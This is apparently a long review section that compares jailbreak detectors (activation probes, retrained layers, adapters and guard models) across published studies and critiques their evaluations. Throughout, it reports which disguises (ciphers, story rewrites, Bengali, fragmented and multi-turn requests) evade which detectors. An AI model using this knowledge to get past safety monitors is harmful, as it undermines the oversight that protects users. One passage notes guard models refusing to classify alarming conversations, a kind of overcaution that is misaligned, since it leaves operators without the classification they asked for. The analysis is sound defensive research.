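Published evaluations often don't meet these standards. Wang, Ji and colleagues describe research on jailbreak guardrails as fragmented, with teams building for particular attacks or settings. They find that evaluations focus on how many attacks a system stops on specific benchmarks, and often leave out false positives and how much compute the system uses.

Their own leaderboard includes all of these but does not compare the systems at matched false-positive rates. It ranks them by the average of five scores, two for security and one each for delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard came first, although 59.7% of the attacks got past it.

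In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results for any probe. Their detector reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and uses a classifier with a curved boundary to decide whether the model should answer. They tested it on Llama 2 7B with nine attacks, using harmful requests from HarmBench. Eight of the attacks never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. They conclude that the method is robust against "unseen jailbreak prompts".

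The probe was tested on attack families it had already seen, although the prompts themselves may have been new. The paper's data for activation analysis contains 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 plain harmful prompts, and 9,830 jailbreaks from the same nine attacks used in the test. The paper describes no separate training set that leaves out any of these attacks, so the result shows that a probe can recognise familiar techniques when they are applied to new requests.

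Some of the attacks with a reported success rate of zero would have scored at or near zero without a detector. Of the nine attacks, GCG never succeeded against the unprotected Llama 2 7B on HarmBench, and ICA succeeded 1% of the time. The paper also reports how often the probe detected each attack. These rates are more informative, and they are close to 100%.

The results by layer suggest that the probe recognises disguises more than harmful requests. At the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, the probe caught 100% of prompts from eight of the attacks but only 50–53% of the plain HarmBench requests, depending on the protected model. In the later layers of Llama 2 and Mistral, the probe caught about 99% of plain requests, so deeper activations do carry information about harm. But surface features such as length and formatting may have been enough to detect the jailbreaks.

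The paper doesn't test the probe on disguised harmless prompts or compare it with a word-count classifier. It reports no false-positive rate, although it sets aside 200 ordinary prompts for testing. Even if the probe had flagged none of them, its true rate could have been as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms in a million exchanges. None of the seven rival defences is a dedicated guard model such as Llama Guard, so the paper provides no evidence on whether a probe or a guard model works better on new jailbreaks.

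### A short protocol

These questions apply to any comparison on stored attacks. Adaptive attacks need tests of their own.

1. Does a "success" mean that the detector recognised a harmful request, recognised a disguise, or prevented harmful help?
2. Did both detectors learn from the same examples? If not, the result compares products rather than designs.
3. Did the researchers keep the whole attack family out of training and threshold-setting, and did they try several families?
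4. Do the detection rates come from the same false-positive rate on the same harmless traffic, and could a real service tolerate that rate?
5. Do the harmless prompts include some that look dangerous and some in the same disguises as the attacks?
6. By how much does each detector beat a word-count classifier on the held-out family?

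## Tests on stored attacks: probes against guard models

A stored attack is a prompt or conversation that researchers have recorded and can use to test any number of detectors. Every detector is tested on the same text, so the results are easy to compare, but attackers can't adjust a prompt after a detector blocks it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a detailed test of this kind. In Anthropic's test, a probe did almost as well as a guard model that needs far more compute. Compared with a prompted language model, the best-documented probe in Google DeepMind's test missed fewer new jailbreaks of one type but twice as many of another.

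### Anthropic's test: new attackers

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe and two guard models as detectors of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. The larger guard was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one came from an internal model about a third of that size. All three classified the reply together with the prompt, and the researchers set each threshold so that the detector refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

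The probe and the guards were trained on the same pool of synthetic exchanges, so differences in training data explain little of the result. The probe used only about a quarter of the pool, because more examples didn't improve it. It was trained on graded scores from another guard model, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, while the guards were trained on yes-or-no labels. Those scores might have helped the probe, but the researchers got similar results with the yes-or-no labels.

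Each label covers a whole exchange, whereas the probe has to score every token as the reply appears. This causes a problem in training. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those paragraphs high scores too. The researchers therefore weight the training error at each position by the probe's current score there. If z_t is the average score over the 16 tokens ending at position t, the weight is

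w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), with the sum running over all positions s.

Scores of −3, −3 and 2 give weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so nearly all of the training error comes from the third position. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a single high score gets most of the weight and a large penalty, which suits a system where one flag cuts off the reply. Probes trained with neither this weighting nor the 16-token averaging let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best.

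The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information. A language model graded each reply against a list of the details a harmful answer would contain, and further filters removed refusals. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it. A detector therefore gets full credit even if it raises the flag after the user has read something dangerous, and the researchers acknowledge that the true attack success rate may be higher.

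With the probe in place, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which was lower than with the smaller guard and almost as low as with the larger one. The paper shows the guards' rates only in a chart, so the exact gap between the probe and the larger guard is hard to determine.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did, though the paper doesn't report how many more. WildChat is general chat, so a detector that readily flags chemistry and biology can stay within 0.1% there while blocking many real scientists' requests. Flagging those topics readily also helps it catch attacks about them. If the researchers had matched the thresholds on science questions, the probe would presumably have missed more attacks.

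The test exchanges all came from people whose attacks were not used in training. This stops a detector from scoring well by recognising one person's favourite template, but it doesn't hold out any attack family from training. Two people can easily invent the same role-play or word-substitution code, and the synthetic training data included known jailbreak techniques. The paper gives no results by family, so the probe could miss most attacks in one family despite the 1.4% average.

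It is also unclear which defences these attackers faced. Anthropic's earlier bounty programmes used systems protected by guard models. If the stored attacks came from such programmes, the attackers were looking for weaknesses in guard models and had no reason to target probes, so the test would make the probe look better than it is.

### Google DeepMind's test: new disguises

Kramár and colleagues came closer to testing on new jailbreaks, because they didn't use their jailbreak collections for training or for setting thresholds. Their detectors read only the prompt and were meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

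They divided the data in three:

- The training set had about 3,200 examples. These were plain requests for cyberattack help, ordinary harmless prompts, harmless security questions and a few longer conversations.
- The validation set had more plain attack requests and ordinary prompts. The researchers used it to set thresholds and to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design.
- The test set added two kinds of disguised request that appeared in neither of the other sets.

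No prompt appeared in more than one set. The harmless prompts also differed between sets. Those in the training set came from users of one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from users of another. The ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, unlike those in the validation set.

For the first kind of disguise, the researchers collected publicly known jailbreaks that change the text mechanically, such as by adding a string of characters found by automated search. They applied these to the plain requests in the test set, which gave 17,108 prompts. Because these include about 40 versions of each request, they carry less information than 17,108 independent requests would. For the second kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each of 431 plain requests as a story in which the attack fit naturally.

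A rewrite can lose the original request's harmful purpose, and a detector would then be right to let it pass. A narrative therefore counted as a successful attack only if it got past the detector and the reply was harmful. A grader judged the reply by comparing it with the answer that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

The probe the researchers selected for further experiments passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with three other probes and three prompted Gemini models on short prompts.

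| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Narratives missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Same probe, single tokens instead of windows | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% |
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 11.41% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 16.78% |
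| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 10.64% | 41.76% | 0.7% | 25.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 6.71% |

The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many narratives, 183 of the 431 compared with 89.

#### Pooling mattered more than the choice of detector

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way but combine the token scores differently. The probe that averages the scores over all tokens missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, while the probe that takes the highest moving average missed 2.95%. The averaging probe missed only 13.69% of the same requests when they were not disguised. It probably did worse on the jailbreaks because many of them surround the request with other text, which dilutes the average.

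The moving-average probe beat Flash on both kinds of disguise but was too sensitive to use. It flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 19.67% for Flash and 11.48% for the selected probe.

Such failures were hard to predict from results on familiar data. One probe came from an early stage of a search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The probe's overall error across all the tests was 2.87%, close to the selected probe's 2.64%, but it missed 42.28% of known jailbreaks. The validation set contained no jailbreaks, so a developer using it to choose between the two probes could not have seen this difference.

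#### At equal false-positive rates, the probe's lead almost disappears

The selected probe flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts as Flash, so part of its lead on known jailbreaks comes from a lower threshold. An appendix allows a fairer comparison. It covers the researchers' earlier rule for choosing probes and thresholds, which gave less weight to missed attacks. The design chosen under that rule flagged almost exactly as many ordinary prompts as Flash.

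| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe design, stricter threshold | 0.21% | 2.01% | 7.67% | 69.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.25% | 14.09% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The probe and the guard model are now about one percentage point apart on known jailbreaks, but the probe is almost 50 points worse on narratives. The probe still flags far fewer harmless security questions, so it would do better if the two were matched on those questions instead. An operator with many customers who work in security might reasonably prefer that match.

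#### Which detector was best overall

The researchers combine the error rates into a weighted average. In the main analysis, the weights are 50 for the rate of false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for each rate of missed attacks, and 2 for each rate of false positives on security questions. The researchers write that the single-token probe in the second row of the first table "outperforms all LLMs". This contradicts the main results table, where that probe has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The probe beats only Flash Lite, which has an error of 3.71%.

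The ranking changes if missed attacks have a weight of 1, as in the researchers' earlier analysis. The selected design then has an error of 0.88%, below Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But the probe highlighted in the text has an error of 0.95%, so even these weights don't support the claim. The researchers raised the weight for missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the earlier weights led to very high miss rates. They warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap. The study therefore supports the weaker conclusion that good probes and prompted Gemini models have similar overall error on this mix of data, but differ greatly on particular parts of it.

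#### What the rivals were

The probes were compared with three prompted classifiers, none of them fine-tuned. The researchers tried eight other instructions, and none beat the original on both kinds of error, so the instruction was probably not the problem. But the probes were trained on 3,200 examples of where Google's security experts draw the line between attack and defence, while the Gemini models had only the instruction. The experiment can't show how well a guard model fine-tuned on the same examples would have done.

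Flash is also an unusual comparison because it is the protected model itself. When asked, it classified about 80% of the narratives as attacks. The selected probe, reading activations from halfway through the same model, caught 58%. Either those activations didn't yet represent the harmful purpose clearly, perhaps because the prompt hadn't included a question about it, or the probe hadn't learned to detect it. The moving-average probe caught 86% from the same layer, though with more false alarms, which suggests that the selected probe was at least part of the problem.

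The way the narratives were produced may also have made them harder for probes to detect than for Flash. Before the final test, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions that produced the narratives, which raised the rate of successful attacks from 20% to 26%. An attack succeeded if it got past a detector, but the paper doesn't specify which detector. If it was a probe, the narratives were partly fitted to the weaknesses of probes.

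### High-stakes conversations: a fine-tuned rival, but a different target

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compares probes with fine-tuned language models, a comparison missing from Google's study. The researchers trained both on the same synthetic data, then tested them on datasets from other sources. The task was to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious real-world consequences. A patient's question about chest pain would count, but a jailbreak that asks for a rude poem would not. The study is therefore evidence about how well the two designs handle unfamiliar text, and only indirectly about jailbreaks.

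GPT-4o wrote the training conversations in a range of tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed examples that a word-count classifier could label from words such as "trivial". The six test datasets included medical notes, requests to use software tools, posts about mental health and hostile prompts in several languages, with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. GPT-4o labeled the cases, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The probes read one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

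The probes had a higher average AUROC than all the one-billion-parameter models, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, and prompted versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the largest prompted models scored higher than the probes. Because one medium-sized fine-tuned model beat the probes and another didn't, these results don't show how a fine-tuned guard would have done in Google's test.

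At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Prompted Llama 3.1 8B caught more than the probes at this rate, despite its lower AUROC. Neither 43% nor 55% is good enough for a detector that blocks users directly, and the researchers recommend probes as a first filter that sends cases on for closer inspection.

The probes improved quickly when the researchers added training examples from the kind of data used in the tests. As few as 32 labelled examples helped noticeably, and with more, the probes outperformed even the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Much of the probes' disadvantage on unfamiliar data therefore came from the mismatch between synthetic and real text. Developers can't add examples of a new family of jailbreaks until it appears.

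Averaging over all tokens was among the best methods here, although it failed badly on Google's known jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole context. A cyberattack request inside a jailbreak, by contrast, may take up only a small part of the prompt. A probe design that does well on one monitoring task can therefore fail on another, even when both involve unfamiliar text.

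In this study, prompted guard models often refused to classify alarming conversations. The researchers therefore gave each model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

### Comparisons with Llama Guard and its successors

Several papers from 2026 compare activation-based detectors with publicly available guard models. None of those discussed here trains both kinds of detector on the same jailbreaks and then tests them on a jailbreak family that neither has seen.

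In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built FrameShield, a detector for jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but change how the prompt presents it. They used GPT-4.1 to generate thousands of prompts, some sharing a goal with different presentations and others sharing a presentation with different goals. They trained a small network on these prompts to split a model's activations into one vector for the goal and another for the presentation. FrameShield uses only the presentation vector. It measures how far a prompt's vector is from those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if that distance is beyond the 95th percentile for the harmless ones.

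On jailbreaks that another language model had written, FrameShield reached 92% accuracy when it read the activations of Mistral 7B, compared with 74% for Llama Guard. But its F1 score was only 0.64, compared with 0.85 for Llama Guard. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed.

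Accuracy and F1 disagree so sharply apparently because the detectors were tested on different mixes of prompts. If every test prompt is an attack, there can be no false alarms, and a detector with accuracy a has an F1 of 2a/(1 + a). For Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.74 this gives 0.85, the reported F1, and its results with the two other protected models fit the formula just as well. FrameShield's accuracy of 0.92 would give 0.96, but its reported F1 is 0.64, which is possible only if attacks made up less than a fifth of the prompts. A detector can score above 80% accuracy on such a mix by flagging nothing, so the accuracy figures are little help in judging which detector is better.

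FrameShield's training also covered similar attacks, since Farzam and colleagues developed its training prompts from the same collection of jailbreaks. They argue that the detector should generalise to new goals because it ignores the goal. Even if it does, that would not show that it generalises to new attack families, which by definition present goals in new ways.

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a detector based on internal states also outperformed Llama Guard. This detector, Hidden State Guard, was the most effective of the five defences compared. It reduced attack success to nearly zero for nine of eleven attacks, with little or no loss of accuracy on harmless prompts. Like Llama Guard, it needs an extra pass through a model, so it lacks the main practical advantage of a probe. The result is evidence about new jailbreaks only to the extent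 that the detector had learned from attacks other than those eleven.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did hold out whole sources of data, but they studied violations of regulations such as data-protection law. Their detector subtracts the average activation vector of violating texts from that of acceptable texts, then scores a new text by how far it lies along the resulting direction. They held out each of their eleven datasets in turn, building the direction from the other ten and testing it on the one held out.

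When the held-out dataset was a collection of regulatory cases, the activation-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.783. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as better than the deployed guards and cite 0.689 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard got that score when they showed it the case as a user's prompt, but it scored 0.749 when they showed it the case as a model's reply. Tested the same way, the open guard model WildGuard (seven billion parameters) scored 0.875 and Qwen3Guard (eight billion) scored 0.908. Both therefore clearly beat the detector on data that was new to it, even though their developers had built them for safety, not regulation.

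A classifier using only word counts averaged 0.728 over all eleven datasets, the same as the detector. On the regulatory cases, word counts scored only 0.523, so the activations contained information that word counts missed. On two collections of legal and financial questions, word counts did better than activations. The detector's direction transferred across domains better than its threshold did. With one threshold fixed for all domains, false-positive rates rose to between 77% and 94%.

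### Languages, ciphers and stories

Wang and colleagues report separate results for each of nine attacks, which can show differences between detectors that a single average would hide. They tested two guard models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They tested no activation probe, but they included Gradient Cuff, which also uses the protected model's internals. It measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. The table shows the share of attempts that each detector let through for five attacks in which all the detectors received the same prompts. The protected model was Llama 3 8B, and the guard models judged only the prompt.

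| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks collected online | 56.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Character strings found by automated search | 39.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Requests broken into fragments | 84.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% | 13.0% |
| Requests in Bengali | 95.2% | 79.7% | 34.9% | 14.9% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 96.7% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 64.8% |

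The newer guards did best on the first two attacks, which usually leave the harmful request in plain English. Gradient Cuff did best on fragments and Bengali, where a guard has to reassemble or translate the request before classifying it. Every detector missed most of the multi-turn attacks.

This is suggestive, but the study did not match the thresholds, and Gradient Cuff flagged more ordinary instructions than any other detector. The test also contained no harmless prompts in Bengali, so a detector could have done well by flagging everything in that language. The Bengali requests also posed little danger, because Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of them without a detector.

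The case for reading activations is stronger with ciphers. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service to teach its model a secret code, then make harmful requests in that code. They kept some ciphers out of the detectors' training for use in testing. Kramár and colleagues cite the study as showing that probes are a stronger defence than language models against cipher attacks specifically. This setting suits probes unusually well because the attacker has taught the cipher to the protected model but not to the guard model. Probes may not have this advantage with a common encoding that both models can read.

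Attacks written as stories, by contrast, are easy to read, but it is hard to notice that a character's instructions would work in real life. A language model told to look for this can reason from the text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught many more of the stories than the selected probe did at the same rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts. Google trained the probe on plain requests, with no disguised requests of this kind, harmful or harmless, from which it could have learned to distinguish what a prompt appears to be about from what its answer could be used for.

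## Tests of detectors built from the model's own layers

Google's selected probe missed many narratives that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations it used, classified correctly when prompted about them. The probe may have used too little of the model. Developers can use more of the model without running a whole second one by appending a question, retraining a copy of the top layer, adding an adapter, or training a larger classifier on the activations. In Anthropic's tests, one retrained layer detected attacks about as well as a separate guard model that uses a quarter as much compute as the protected model.

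### What each design shares and trains

A suffix probe reads the protected model's activations after an appended question. It reuses the whole model, and only a linear classifier needs training. Anthropic's version appends about 90 words to the prompt: a warning that harmful content may be disguised as fiction or in code words, a question about whether the dialogue contains harmful biological information, and the start of an answer, so that the next word should be "harmful" or "not". This text comes after the prompt, so it doesn't alter the prompt's activations. The model's reply stays the same as long as the system discards the added text before the model replies.

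A *retrained layer* is a copy of the model's last layer, or last few layers, that developers fine-tune as a classifier. The text passes through the lower layers once, then through both the original top layers, which produce the reply, and the copy, which classifies the text. The original layers keep their weights, so ordinary replies don't change. Anthropic's retrained layers use the same appended question as the suffix probe and learn to complete it with "harmful" or "not".

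A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Where the original model uses a matrix W, the adapted one uses

W + sBA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32 adds only about 262,000. Training adjusts A, B and a small output layer, and leaves W alone. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, switch the adapter on to classify text and off to chat, which restores the original chat model exactly.

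LoRA-Guard saves memory but little computation. Its adapters change the activations at every layer above the first one they modify, so classification needs a separate pass through the model. *RedVisor* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, places its adapter only at the top layer, so the model can reuse the intermediate results from the scan when it writes its reply.

A *pooled head* is a larger probe that learns how to combine activations from many tokens and layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro combine the token vectors within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. Training changes only the head. Like any probe, it affects the reply only if the operator acts on its score.

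### Anthropic's comparison with smaller guards

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared suffix probes and retrained layers with separate guard models. The protected model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The guards were four smaller models from the same family, which used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the protected model's compute. All the detectors classified only the prompt.

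The 70,000 or so synthetic prompts that trained all the detectors included jailbreak templates, ciphers, other languages and prefilled openings for the model's reply. The harmful test prompts came from two sources:

- About 4,000 were dangerous biological questions that the researchers had disguised, using some techniques from the training data and some that were absent from it.
- About 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier constitutional classifiers. The researchers kept prompts that had produced a harmful reply, according to the output classifier.

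They ranked the detectors by log-space AUROC, which covers only low false-positive rates.

| Detector | Added compute, as a share of the protected model's | Detection on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over all tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% guard |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% guards |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% guards |
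| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | Similar to the 25% guard |

The first two probes have the same weights because the researchers trained one probe on the mean activations and then scored prompts with it in two ways. Switching from the mean to the highest moving average alone moved the probe from below the smallest guard to above the 2% guard. Pooling had a similarly large effect in Google's test, but those probes were trained separately.

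The researchers built classifiers by retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. Any gain from retraining more layers was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, and all of the classifiers performed slightly worse than a fully retrained copy of the large model.

The compute figures are only illustrative, to keep details of the model's architecture confidential, so they can't settle close comparisons. The 0.1% given for a linear probe is far above the roughly 0.001% calculated from the operation count for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B. The researchers say the retrained layer adds the compute of one layer, but their figure for it is 4.25%, compared with 3% for the suffix probe, which suggests that most of the 4.25% comes from the appended question.

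The share also depends on prompt length. If the question takes about 120 tokens, it adds 3% to a 4,000-token prompt but 30% to a 400-token prompt. On short prompts, a retrained layer with this question could need more compute than the 25% guard. A moving-average probe doesn't have this problem.

### Better on new prompts than the training data suggested

The retrained layers clearly beat much smaller guards on the test attacks, even though their *validation loss* was no better. Validation loss is the average error on prompts that resemble the training data but that the classifier has not yet learned from. The researchers measured it on the last 100 batches of training, which were still new to each classifier because it went through the data only once.

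Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model underneath helps the classifier generalise to unfamiliar prompts. A small guard can achieve a low loss by learning patterns in the synthetic data, but those patterns may not hold for a real attacker's prompt. The large model presumably already represents more of what an unusual prompt means, which gives a single retrained layer better features to use.

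Part of the mismatch could come from comparing two different measures. Loss depends on the probabilities a classifier gives, while AUROC depends only on their order. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt 0.6 and every harmless prompt 0.4 has a perfect AUROC, but its loss is 0.51, not far below the 0.69 it would get by giving every prompt 0.5. A retrained layer might rank prompts well without giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. Comparing AUROC on familiar and unfamiliar prompts would show how much of the mismatch this explains.

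Another possible explanation is that a classifier with few trainable weights can't learn as many quirks of the synthetic data. If that were the main reason, retraining the whole model should have made detection worse, but detection improved slightly. The researchers' explanation fits this result more easily. Under either explanation, a developer who used validation loss to choose between a retrained layer and a small guard could easily pick the worse detector.

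### How new the attacks were

The published score combines results on disguises from the training data, unseen disguises and red-team prompts, so it doesn't measure how well any detector handled the unseen disguises alone. A retrained layer could match the 25% guard overall and still do worse on the unseen disguises.

The red-team prompts weren't aimed at these detectors either, because the attackers were working against Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the probes or retrained layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. The test set is also limited by how prompts were selected, which would have excluded any attack whose harmful reply fooled the output classifier.

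The small guards may also have been undertrained. Each was trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that planned to run a small guard on all its traffic would train it for longer. The researchers say that more data, or training a small guard to imitate a larger one, might shift the results back in favour of separate guards.

### Pooled heads on an unfamiliar dataset

Meyoyan and Del Corro tested how well their heads transfer to another dataset. They trained three heads on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 89,000 plain and adversarial examples, using the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. They then tested the heads on more WildGuardMix prompts and on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts that includes jailbreak attempts. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

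| Detector | Trained or total parameters | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | about 3,000 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Learned weights for tokens and layers | 100,000 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention head | 35 million | 88.6 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.9 | 70.8 |

The choice of head mattered far more on ToxicChat, the unfamiliar dataset. Fixed pooling was almost 20 points behind the self-attention head there, compared with about 6 points on WildGuardMix. The self-attention head was larger and had more capacity to learn shortcuts, but it transferred better, perhaps because it could pick out the few tokens and layers that carried the signal.

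WildGuard is a useful comparison because its developers made WildGuardMix to train it. The self-attention head matched it using a smaller language model and a similar source of training data. But Meyoyan and Del Corro took WildGuard's scores from another paper and restricted their own ToxicChat test to human-annotated prompts, so the test sets may differ. They also tried about 100 configurations per dataset. They treat the comparison as indicative, and a two-point lead doesn't show that the head is better.

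ToxicChat is also a new dataset rather than a held-out attack family, and its labels cover toxicity in general. Meyoyan and Del Corro caution that their heads may "fail silently" on new kinds of harm and new jailbreak strategies. They think a dedicated guard may still be necessary where these change quickly.

Llama 3.2 3B took 26 milliseconds on average to read a prompt and produce one token. Adding the largest head, which uses self-attention, raised this to 40 milliseconds, even though the head adds only about 1% more operations under the 2N rule. Much of the delay probably comes from starting the head's 30 separate attention modules and moving data between them. Running WildGuard before Llama raised the total to 100 milliseconds.

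### Adapters on unfamiliar data

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on BeaverTails, a set of labelled prompts and replies, and compared it with a version without adapters, in which they trained only the output layer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the version without adapters caught 91% of harmful examples and flagged 30% of harmless ones, while LoRA-Guard caught 88% and flagged 15%. Adapting the layers therefore helped, at least on examples from the same dataset.

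The results on other datasets were mixed. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, LoRA-Guard had an AUPRC of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for Llama Guard 3 8B. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of a detector's flags are correct as it catches more of the harmful examples, and a perfect detector scores 1. On ToxicChat, both did poorly, with LoRA-Guard at 0.36 and Llama Guard at 0.32. Removing ToxicChat's known jailbreaks didn't improve performance, so they were probably not the main cause of the low scores.

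Elesedy and colleagues also report that LoRA-Guard flagged about half the harmless examples in OpenAI's dataset. That rate doesn't fit their other figures, which imply about 20%. The AUPRC is a safer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on one threshold.

A newer adapter, ToRA, avoids most of the delay of a second pass. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) built it on Qwen3 0.6B in *Run One, Get Two*, where it covers the top 14 of the model's 28 layers. The classifier processes each new token with the adapted weights but reuses the protected model's stored results for earlier tokens, and it never writes to that store. The researchers also had to control how the chip rounds numbers, because processing two versions of a token together can slightly change the results for both. With their method, the protected model's calculations were identical whether the classifier was on or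 off, before the compiler introduced small rounding differences of its own.

ToRA added 3.5% to the time per token, compared with 86% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard of the same size. ToRA also added about 41% to the number of operations, but a chip serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights, so it can do extra calculations with the same weights with little added time. Zibakhsh and colleagues say the advantage may shrink on servers that handle many users at once, which have less idle capacity.

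ToRA's average F1 score was 81.4 across eight sets of replies and 86.3 across nine sets of prompts, compared with 80.4 and 84.6 for the guard. On benchmarks that were not a source of its training data, ToRA led by 2.7 points for replies and 0.9 for prompts. This is the best evidence here that an adapter can match a separate guard on unfamiliar data, but it is weak evidence about new jailbreaks, because a new benchmark can contain old techniques and the guard was trained on different data.

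### A better backbone or the model's own state?

A detector built from the protected model has two possible advantages, which are easy to confuse. Its *backbone*, the language model underneath the classifier, may be much larger than a typical guard. The detector also reads the state of the same model that the attacker is targeting.

A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it reads. An exact copy of the protected model, used as a guard, would compute the same activations from the same conversation, apart from rounding. Reading the protected model's activations directly saves the compute needed to run the copy but adds no information. Those activations can offer an advantage only over the activations of a different model, for example if an attacker has taught the protected model a cipher that the other model can't decode.

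The backbone explains Anthropic's results better than access to the attacked model's internal state does. The red-team prompts had jailbroken Claude 3.5 models, but the retrained layer was built on a Claude 3 Sonnet model and did well on the prompts without that access. The fully retrained copy of the large model, in effect a separate guard that needs a lot of compute, did slightly better.

Zibakhsh and colleagues tested the stored state more directly. They trained one classifier that used the protected model's stored results for earlier tokens and another that computed its own. Both adapted all 28 layers. The first had F1 scores of 81.4 on replies and 86.7 on prompts, and the second had 81.2 and 86.5. Sharing the protected model's state saved memory but hardly affected detection. However, other models had written the replies in these benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence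 about the state of a model that is complying with a jailbreak.

Backbone size has a less consistent effect. Researchers at Ant Group trained the same attention-based probe on a smaller and a larger Ling 3.0 model (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). With the larger model, average F1 rose from 0.856 to 0.867 on prompts and from 0.851 to 0.873 on replies, but the probe was no better at locating where a reply became harmful. LoRA-Guard barely improved with a larger backbone, with an AUPRC on OpenAI's dataset of 0.85 at one billion parameters and 0.86 at eight billion.

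The quality of the underlying model may matter more than its size. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on several models to detect prompt injections. The average F1 was 0.81 with BERT-base, an older and much smaller model, 0.83 with Qwen2 1.5B, and 0.87 with both the one-billion and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The classifiers were trained on 500 examples from each benchmark, so the scores are useful for comparing the models' features but don't measure performance on new attacks.

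Fine-tuning can also make up for a smaller backbone. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained four probes on Qwen2.5 32B and fine-tuned the 7B version as a guard on the same dataset. They tested both on replies generated by the 32B model, so the probes had a larger backbone and access to the protected model's internal state. The guard still ranked finished replies better, with an AUROC of 0.995 against 0.982 for the best probe.

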